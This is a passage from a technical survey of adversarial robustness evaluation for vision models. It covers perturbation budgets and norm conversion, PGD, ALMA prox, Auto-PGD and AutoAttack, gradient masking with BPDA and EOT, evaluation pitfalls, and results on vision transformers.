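Croce and colleagues accept much of the criticism of norms but argue that robustness to small norm-bounded changes is necessary, though not sufficient. If the label holds throughout the ball, a model that fails there is faulty, however it behaves elsewhere. They mention alternatives closer to human perception, including limits on spatial distortion, colour shifts, and changes inside a generative model. A norm is simpler, since anyone can check whether an image obeys the limit. An experimenter worried about visible changes in smooth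 regions can lower ε until even the sky looks unchanged, but the limit is then stricter than necessary for the rest of the picture.

For photographs of clearly different objects, 4/255 or 8/255 seems a reasonable choice even when the change is visible. For medical images or closely related classes, someone has to check the attacked images by eye.

### Converting between norms and units

For a change $\delta$ to an image with $n$ colour values,

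$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The ℓ2 length reaches the upper limit when every value moves by the same amount, and PGD with sign steps often comes close to that limit. For a 224 × 224 colour image, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 388, so an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 388 × 0.0314, or about 12.2. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes. Its last column shows how far each value moves if the attacker spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly.

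| Image | Colour values | Largest ℓ2 length at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Change per value at ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.88 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33/255 |
| Cityscapes, 2048 × 1024 | 6,291,456 | 78.7 | 0.05/255 |

The same number is therefore a very different budget in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. An ℓ2 limit of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image would allow an even change of only about a fiftieth of one 8-bit level. The two standard CIFAR-10 budgets also differ, since the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length up to about 3.5 times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. However, the ℓ2 limit also allows some perturbations that the ℓ∞ limit forbids, such as changing a single colour value by half its full range.

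An ℓ2 budget also can't be interpreted without knowing the image resolution. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) handles this well by using separate ranges for ℓ2 budgets (0.125 to 2.0) and ℓ∞ budgets (2/255 to 32/255), and by reporting the average size of the actual perturbations in both norms.

Preprocessing is a frequent source of error. Many ImageNet models take standardised inputs. The software subtracts the channel's mean from each pixel value and divides by the channel's standard deviation, which is 0.229 for red. A change of 8/255, or 0.0314, in a red value then becomes 0.0314/0.229, or about 0.137. Applying ε = 0.0314 directly to the standardised values allows a change of only about 1.8/255 in the original red values, so the model looks more robust than it is. The opposite mistake, applying ε = 0.137 to raw pixels, allows a change of about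 35/255.

The step size and the clipping limits need the same conversion. With a mean of 0.485, valid red values run from −2.12 to 2.25 after standardisation. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 would raise every dark red value to medium brightness, a far larger change than the attack itself makes.

*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) defines its budgets on raw pixels and converts them for models with standardised inputs. A simpler way to keep the budget in pixel units is to make standardisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on values from 0 to 1. This also avoids distorting the ℓ2 norm, because the three channels have slightly different standard deviations and an ℓ2 ball in standardised values is therefore not an ℓ2 ball in pixel values.

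Budgets in older papers need particular care because they may not be on a scale from 0 to 1. In their best-known ImageNet example, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the classifier GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007. They explained this value as the smallest 8-bit difference after GoogLeNet had converted the image to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1 that difference would be 0.0039, so the network must have used a wider range. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applied to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't a tenth of the brightness range.

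### Rounding to 8 bits

PGD works with decimal numbers, but an ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the attack moves a pixel from 100 to 100.25, saving the image rounds it back to 100. With ε = 0.25/255, every value rounds back this way, so the saved image is identical to the original. Rounding can also enlarge a change. With ε = 0.67/255, a change of 0.67 rounds up to 1, which exceeds the budget.

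If the attacker has to deliver a file, for example by uploading a picture to a website, pixel values can only change by whole levels. The smallest useful budget is then 1/255, which lets each value move one level up or down, and the attack should search among whole levels from the start. Kurakin and colleagues in effect did this by taking steps of one level.

Rounding doesn't matter when a tester passes decimal values straight to the network to find out how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which compares attacks on segmentation models, includes 0.25/255 among its budgets. Errors at that level show that a model is very sensitive, but they don't show that anyone could fool it with an image stored at 8 bits per channel.

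### Why one budget is not enough

Matyasko and colleagues used perturbation budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 for models with ordinary training, and 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 for models with strong adversarial training. At 1/255, all six of their attacks cut the pixel accuracy of an undefended Cityscapes model from 95.3% to below 4%, so a larger budget could lower it only slightly further. On an adversarially trained Pascal VOC model, the same six attacks at 4/255 left pixel accuracy between 88.7% and 89.2%, compared with 92.7% on clean images. Testing two such models at a single budget can show which is more robust, but it can't measure both well or separate strong attacks from weak ones where all succeed or all fail.

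Plotting accuracy against ε avoids having to choose a single budget. Mądry and colleagues did this for their adversarially trained networks. At budgets smaller than the one used in training, accuracy was at least as high as at the training budget. On MNIST, where the training budget was 0.3, accuracy fell sharply just above 0.3, a drop that a single measurement at 0.3 would not have shown.

The robustness curves of two models can also cross, so testing at one budget may not show which model is more robust at another. Halmosi and Jelasity compared two segmentation models that they had trained only on attacked images, one with PGD and one with an attack that also targets the network's internal features. The second model was more robust to changes below 0.015, the range they considered invisible. But for most images, it took a much larger change to make the PGD-trained model get nearly all pixels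 wrong.

A plot of accuracy against ε can also reveal a weak attack. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so accuracy under the worst possible change can never rise with ε. If the measured accuracy does rise, the attack has missed changes that worked at a smaller ε. By ε = 0.5, accuracy should be no better than guessing, since the attacker can turn every image the same grey. Mądry and colleagues made this argument against earlier work that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

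### The smallest change that succeeds

An attacker can also fix the damage and look for the smallest change that causes it, as Szegedy and colleagues did. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that the size then varies from image to image. For classifiers, such a search is closely linked to accuracy at a fixed budget. If $r(x)$ is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify $x$, or zero if it is already wrong, then

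$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon = \text{share of images with } r(x) > \varepsilon$$

One search per image therefore produces the whole curve. For segmentation, the experimenter first has to decide how many wrong pixels count as success.

Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023), designed an attack of this kind. The ideal problem, in which $z_{k,i}$ is the model's logit for class $k$ at pixel $i$, is

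$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k z_{k,i}(x+\delta) \neq y_i \ \text{ for every pixel } i, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^m$$

An attack on a classifier has to meet one such condition, whereas an attack on a full Cityscapes image has to meet more than two million. The conditions also have no useful gradient, so the ALMA prox attack replaces each one with a smooth quantity: the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. This ratio is negative when the pixel is misclassified, and multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change it.

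Each pixel has a penalty with its own weight, which can grow while the pixel is classified correctly and shrink once it is misclassified. This is an augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way to handle constraints in optimisation. A scaling factor shared by all pixels also rises when fewer than 99% of them are misclassified and falls otherwise. The attack ignores unlabelled pixels and gradually drops up to 1% of the labelled ones, always those hardest to misclassify, so that they don't enlarge the whole perturbation.

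The ℓ∞ norm itself is awkward for gradient methods because it depends only on the largest entry of $\delta$. Proximal splitting handles it separately. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the penalties and then shrinks the result by solving

$$\min_p \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|p - \delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|p\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + p \in [0,1]^m$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size. The solution cuts every entry down to a common cap $\beta$, and a quick search finds the best cap. For example, if $\delta = (5, 3, 1)$ and $\lambda = 4$, and the limits on pixel values play no part, the best cap is 2 and the result is $(2, 2, 1)$. PGD also clips each entry to a cap, but there the cap is the fixed ε, while here the attack recalculates it at every iteration. (The full version also rescales the steps for each colour value, as the Adam optimiser does.)

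Rony and colleagues ran 500 iterations per image and counted an attack as successful if at least 99% of the labelled pixels were wrong. They acknowledge that any threshold is arbitrary. For comparison, they adapted PGD to search for the smallest ε at which it succeeded, using 13 rounds of 40 steps, or 520 gradient computations. They also tested Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which adds up gradient steps until enough pixels are wrong, and PDPGD, another attack that minimises the norm. The table gives the median perturbation size for untargeted attacks in units of 1/255, with each failure counted as 255.

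| Attack | Pascal VOC, DeepLabV3+ | Pascal VOC, HRNet | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 | 152.08 | 255 | 255 |
| PGD, logit ratio | 7.22 | 11.11 | 17.75 | 84.22 |
| DAG, larger step | 5.69 | 8.80 | 6.30 | 8.83 |
| PDPGD | 0.73 | 1.52 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

All four models had ordinary training, and SegFormer is based on a transformer. Judging by PGD with cross-entropy, an attacker would need a change to the first of the four models' input images 250 times as large as the one ALMA prox found with slightly less computation. On the Cityscapes DeepLabV3+ model, ALMA prox succeeded on every image with a change below 0.55/255, which left an mIoU of 2.1%. Rony and colleagues contrast this with Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2018), who found an mIoU of about 50% at 1/255 using FGSM and its iterative version.

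Targeted attacks on Cityscapes needed larger perturbations, with medians of 1.15/255 for DeepLabV3+ and 0.65/255 for SegFormer. The target was a plausible street layout, based on the most common label at each position in the training images. An adversarially trained DeepLabV3 model was somewhat more robust, with Cityscapes medians of 0.81/255 for untargeted attacks and 3.64/255 for targeted ones.

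Most of the untargeted changes are too small to survive rounding to 8-bit values, and Rony and colleagues note that neither their attack nor any of the others they tested produces valid 8-bit images. The 99% criterion is also demanding. Getting every pixel wrong takes at least as large a change as getting one chosen region wrong, so an attacker who only wants to hide a pedestrian may need a smaller change than these figures suggest. The method is slow, taking about 24 hours to attack the Cityscapes validation set with the largest model.

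A reported minimum is only the smallest change that the attack found, and a smaller one may exist. When Halmosi and Jelasity ran ALMA prox on two models trained on half clean and half attacked images, it failed to make the model misclassify 99% of the pixels in a significant share of the test images. DAG, which is much weaker against ordinary models, was the most successful attack on both. They then ran ALMA prox, DAG and PDPGD on every image and kept the smallest successful change that any of them found.

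## What it means for an attack to be strong

Researchers may call an attack "strong" because it has a larger perturbation budget, does more damage within the same budget, does the same damage in fewer steps, or does damage across many models. An attack can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another.

The experimenter chooses the budget, and a larger one makes almost any attack more damaging, so comparing methods requires holding the budget fixed, and preferably the computation too. Matyasko and colleagues gave all their segmentation attacks the same ε, 300 steps, one random start and the same step-size rule, so any difference in damage came from the loss function each attack tried to increase.

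Doing the same damage in fewer steps matters most during adversarial training, which attacks every batch of images. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, note that large-scale training is limited to a few attack steps, so the result depends on how effective those steps are. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) saves computation in testing by giving low priority to images the attack probably cannot break.

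Speed matters much less in a final evaluation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a model whose adversarial examples take ten seconds to find is no more robust than one whose examples take one second. The number of steps is also a poor measure of strength. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the loss in ordinary PGD levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps gave no better results.

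No attack is the strongest on every model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that each attack relies on assumptions about the model, which may not hold for other models. Matyasko and colleagues therefore compare attacks by their average rank over many models, datasets and budgets. This helps in choosing a default attack, but the top-ranked attack may still fail badly on a particular model.

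### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. Images that the model already gets wrong count as errors, because the attacker can leave them alone. The attack success rate is usually the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. If $A$ is the accuracy on clean images and $R$ the robust accuracy, then

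$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{A - R}{A}$$

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those. Robust accuracy is 20%, and the attack's success rate is 600/800, or 75%. Some papers divide by all 1,000 images instead, which gives 60%. If they also count the 200 existing errors as successes, they get 80%. Carlini and colleagues point out that some papers count any change of label as a success, even a change from a wrong label to the right one.

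Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 87.1% on clean images to 44.0% under attack, and that of a network by Pang and colleagues (2020) fell from 80.9% to 43.5%. The first network has the higher robust accuracy, but the attack also has a higher success rate against it (49.5% against 46.2%) because its accuracy on clean images was higher to begin with. An attack has a success rate of zero against a model that gives every image the same label, even though such a model is useless.

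A targeted attack that fails to produce its chosen label may still produce another wrong one, so a low targeted success rate does not imply high robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reported targeted success rates on ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed there by changing the label from German shepherd to Doberman, an error that may not matter much.

### Why the lowest result is the best estimate

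Let $R^*$ be the true robust accuracy, the accuracy that would remain if the attacker found a successful change wherever one existed within the budget. The measured accuracy $R$ exceeds $R^*$ by the share of images on which the attack missed such a change. Every valid attack therefore gives an upper bound on $R^*$, and the lowest measured accuracy is the closest to it.

Combining attacks image by image lowers the measured accuracy further. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack breaks images 1 to 6 and another breaks images 4 to 8. The first leaves 40% accuracy and the second leaves 50%, but an attacker who tries both breaks eight images and leaves 20%. On one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, the best single attack left 31.2% accuracy and four attacks together left 29.4%.

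The argument holds only for valid attacks, in which the altered image stays within the stated budget and keeps its true label, and the complete defence gets it wrong. A mistake in converting ε can push the measured accuracy below $R^*$. Randomised models, which add noise or make random choices each time they run, sometimes err by chance. An experimenter who tried the same image many times and kept the worst answer would credit the attack with those errors. In some of their tests, Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the model gave a wrong label ten times out of ten.

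An upper bound alone is not enough to tell how far below it the true robust accuracy is. For a few networks, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound. Croce and Hein measured 93.96% on an MNIST network with a proven minimum of 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. Most networks have no useful proof of this kind.

This makes it difficult to compare defences from different papers. If one defence keeps 60% accuracy under a short PGD attack and another keeps 50% under a much heavier one, their true accuracies could be anything up to 60% and 50% respectively, so neither has been shown to be better. Using the same attack on both helps, but it may work on one and fail on the other. Croce and Hein measured 44.8% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' network and 89.5% for one by Pang and colleagues under a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy. When they switched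 to a different loss, the first network kept 44.3% and the second fell to zero.

Carlini and colleagues recommend running the same varied set of attacks on both defences being compared and keeping the worst result for each image. For an older defence, they say, a paper should use the lowest accuracy anyone has since measured, even if the original paper claimed more. A paper can also understate an older defence's accuracy. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the paper that introduced the Sabre defence reported 30% accuracy for PGD training at ε = 0.3, when the correct figure is above 90%. This made Sabre look far better by comparison.

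### Why PGD stalls

PGD uses a fixed step size, so it can overshoot a maximum, and it has no way to detect this. Croce and Hein also note that ordinary PGD steps in the same way whether it runs for 10 iterations or 1,000, although a longer run could explore more widely at first.

The cross-entropy loss causes a different failure. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

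where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. If the model is almost certain of the true class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. Take a classifier with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, and multiply all its logits by 200. It gives every image the same label as before, but the probability of "dog" is now about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero and PGD cannot move.

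Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, made the attack far more effective.

Athalye and colleagues use "gradient masking" for any case in which a model lacks gradients useful to an attacker. The adversarial examples still exist, and another search method can find them. Masking can arise by accident during training, as in networks trained only on FGSM images, or from the design of the defence.

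### Auto-PGD and the difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to adjust its own step size, which leaves the number of steps as the only setting. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the whole ball at once, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

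- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After APGD halves the step size, it resumes from the best point it has found. With ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. If APGD halves it at each of the first four checkpoints, the step size reaches 1/255 after step 70. The attack therefore searches widely at first and then refines its best result.

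Each update also keeps part of the previous move, a technique called momentum. If $z^{t+1}$ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, APGD moves to

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)$$

To deal with the vanishing gradient, Croce and Hein replaced the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which ALMA prox also uses, with the opposite sign:

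$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the true label "cat" has the logit 2, the DLR is $-(2-1)/(2-0) = -0.5$. Multiplying all the logits by 200 or adding the same constant to each leaves the DLR at −0.5.

The DLR is also a better guide to whether the attack has succeeded, because it is positive only when the predicted label is wrong. Cross-entropy can be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one. If the true class has a probability of 0.40 and three other classes have 0.20 each, the prediction is correct and the loss is 0.92. If the true class has 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first image, although only the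 second is an adversarial example.

The older margin loss of Carlini and Wagner is the numerator of the DLR. It is also positive only for wrong labels, but it changes with the scale of the logits. The table shows the average robust accuracy of 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness after attacks with each loss. The PGD column gives the version that most often did best, which used momentum and steps of ε/4.

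| Loss | PGD with momentum | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The better step-size rule lowered average accuracy by one or two points, while replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered it by more than four. The margin loss and the DLR loss gave similar accuracy on average, but on individual networks accuracy was up to 21 points higher with the margin loss than with the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower.

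### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, so that anyone could test a classifier without tuning the attacks. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

- APGD with cross-entropy makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR makes nine runs of 100 steps, one towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.
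- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, using the same nine target classes, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries to the model and no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, all from published defence papers, and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, by Qin and colleagues, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack also gave a lower accuracy than reported in all nine further tests of randomised defences.

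The table gives five of the CIFAR-10 results, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. Besides networks already described, it includes one by Zhang and Xu (2020) and one by Xiao and colleagues (2020).

| Network | Original claim | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
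| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other on Mądry and colleagues' network, but at least one attack failed badly on each of the other four. Xiao and colleagues' network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its scores jump as the image changes and its gradients are of little use to an attack. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best. Zhang and Xu's network appeared more than 20 points more robust than Mądry and colleagues', but turned out to be less robust.

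Across all 49 networks, APGD with the DLR loss was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. The largest shortfall was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. By this measure, the DLR version is the safest single choice, although it was not always the most damaging.

### Masked gradients in published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks but did not prove it. Seven defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the threat model (the limits on the attacker) that each paper set.

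Some defences include a step with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the value leave the row unchanged, and the rest flip a digit. To attack such a network, Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unaltered to get its output, but replaced the encoding with a similar smooth function when they computed the gradient. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For a defence that cleans up the image first, the replacement can simply return its input, because cleaning barely changes the image.

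The original paper on thermometer encoding claimed 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and 80% with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding made the network easier to attack. The network with the encoding had been trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

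A defence that makes random choices can also mislead an attacker, because the gradient from one run may not suit the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many runs. One defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture, and its designers considered an attack over all the random choices computationally impossible. Their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images the classifier had originally got right, and EOT reduced it to 0%.

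In other defences, long chains of computation make the gradient vanish or explode. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to move each image towards more typical ones before classifying it. Its paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which BPDA reduced to 9%. The two defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either.

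An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen recent defences they studied. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, and were usually PGD with a well-chosen loss.

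Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This limits what AutoAttack can establish, but it doesn't contradict Croce and Hein, who present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. For an ordinary network with adversarial training, the robustness AutoAttack measures is probably close to the true value, since far heavier attacks have found few additional adversarial examples on such networks. A defence with random or non-differentiable parts needs an attack designed for it.

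### Checks that expose a weak attack

An experimenter can often detect a failing attack without knowing the true robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether accuracy falls noticeably, which would mean the attack had not finished. At ε = 8/255 with a step size of 1/255, they expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one published case needed a million.

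More starting points may strengthen an attack considerably even when more steps barely do. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack increased to 100 steps. An outside tester measured 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts on a sample of 1,000 images. The sample adds an uncertainty of about 1.6 points, too small to account for the whole drop.

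A multi-step attack should also cause more errors than a single-step one. In the original tests of Sabre, accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under FGSM. Its designers should have taken this as a sign that PGD was not working. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that fixing one line of code breaks the defence. PGD can also be checked against random noise. If 100,000 random points within the ball include an adversarial example that PGD missed, the gradient search is faulty.

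Testing with a very large ε can also expose a weak attack, as it did in the FGSM tests that Mądry and colleagues criticised. If the attack fails on some images even with no limit on how much it can change them, it contains an error or the gradient is masked.

A gradient-free attack has less information than a white-box attack and should normally do worse. Square Attack's success on Xiao and colleagues' network clearly indicates masking. A small advantage over white-box attacks is weaker evidence, because Square Attack was also the best single attack on all nine MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's tests, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, where it led by two points. Adversarial examples from another model can also reveal masking. Images made to fool an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack in the original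 paper had reduced it only to 80%.

Passing these checks does not prove that a defence works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises papers that treat the absence of five warning signs, listed by Athalye and colleagues, as proof that gradients are sound. Some defences that add random noise show none of these signs but still mask their gradients. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their own checklist. The remaining check is for someone to try to break the full defence, including any preprocessing, with an adaptive attack.

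### Current practice

AutoAttack remains the usual test for classifiers. Matyasko and colleagues called it a standard benchmark in 2026, and RobustBench uses it to rank models at a fixed perturbation budget. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models in RobustBench's four main rankings. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 had 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under AutoAttack. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.0% under the same attack.

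A shared attack makes these figures far easier to compare than claims from separate papers, but they are still upper bounds. Developers can also tune a model to a known test, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to the attack used in its training. Bunzel objects that robust accuracy does not show how much accuracy a model loses on clean images. On those images, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, depending on the ranking.

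*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) combines FGSM and PGD, rather than using AutoAttack, for its main results and compares them with AutoAttack separately. Two training set-ups improved robustness under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant. The paper also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Easy detection matters only if a system includes a detector, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it too.

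Stronger tests continue to overturn published claims of robustness. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) reports that a combination of ten attacks reduced several supposedly robust segmentation models to almost zero accuracy. For classifiers, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which new defences are broken by adaptive attacks. Adversarial training has held up, but according to the paper it scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy, and gives little protection against kinds of change absent from training.

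## Attacks on vision transformer classifiers

PGD works the same way on a vision transformer (ViT) as on a convolutional network, except that the gradient takes a different path from the loss to the pixels. That path shapes the perturbation's pattern and may cause PGD to miss some of a transformer's weaknesses.

### From the loss to the pixels

In a ViT, backpropagation runs from the loss to the logits, then to the class token or the averaged patch tokens, and back through every attention layer to the tokens that entered the first one. The last stretch is the patch embedding. If $x_j$ is the list of pixel values in patch $j$, $E$ the learned linear map and $e_j$ the position embedding, then

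$$t_j = E x_j + e_j, \qquad \nabla_{x_j} L = E^{\top} \nabla_{t_j} L$$

Attention mixes the tokens in later layers, so $\nabla_{t_j} L$ includes patch $j$'s effect on the rest of the image. But the final multiplication by $E^{\top}$ treats each patch separately, so two neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch boundary get their gradients from different tokens. In a convolutional network, the same overlapping filters usually cover both pixels.

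The perturbation should therefore show traces of the patch grid. Bhojanapalli and colleagues plotted PGD perturbations for ViTs and for ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers. The ViT perturbations lined up with the patch boundaries, while the ResNet perturbations had less spatial structure. For both, the changes were largest around the foreground object.

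Adversarial training also changes the pattern of the perturbations. Debenedetti and colleagues took PGD perturbations for 5,000 ImageNet images, stretched them to the full brightness range, and gave them to an ordinary classifier without the photographs. For perturbations made against an adversarially trained transformer, the classifier's top five predictions included the photograph's class 43.9% of the time. The figure was 38.4% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and about 0.8% for ordinary versions of both networks. To fool the adversarially trained models, PGD had to add or erase recognisable parts of objects.

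### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Early studies of ViTs disagreed on this. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ViTs with ResNets of 23 to 965 million parameters. Some models were trained only on ImageNet (1.3 million images), while others were first pretrained on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) or JFT-300M (300 million). The attacks used a budget of 1/255 on 1,000 validation images, and PGD took eight steps, each an eighth of the budget.

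PGD caused more errors than FGSM, and larger models and larger training sets generally gave more robustness. The comparison between the two families depended on the training data and on the attack:

- Among models trained only on ImageNet, the ViTs were more robust than ResNets of similar size, especially against PGD.
- Among models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the ResNets were more robust to FGSM and the ViTs to PGD.
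- Among models pre-trained on JFT-300M, robustness to FGSM rose with size in both families, but robustness to PGD improved little beyond about 300 million parameters.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that FGSM does relatively well on ViTs because of the patch embedding. One large linear layer covers a whole patch, so even a single gradient gives a pattern coordinated over many pixels. With several steps, PGD can build such a pattern against a ResNet too. But the PGD attack they used was light. Its eight steps of 1/8 level add up to one level, so a colour that starts at its original value reaches the edge of its allowed range only if every step goes in the same direction.

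In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) used much larger budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.062 (about 16/255) on ImageNet. They attacked ordinary ViTs, ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNets pre-trained on a large dataset. The table gives some of their results.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | APGD |
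|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 | 99.1% | 56.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BiT-M-R101x3 | 98.7% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 93.8% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-L/16 | 82.0% | 27.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, BiT-M-R152x4 | 85.3% | 60.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
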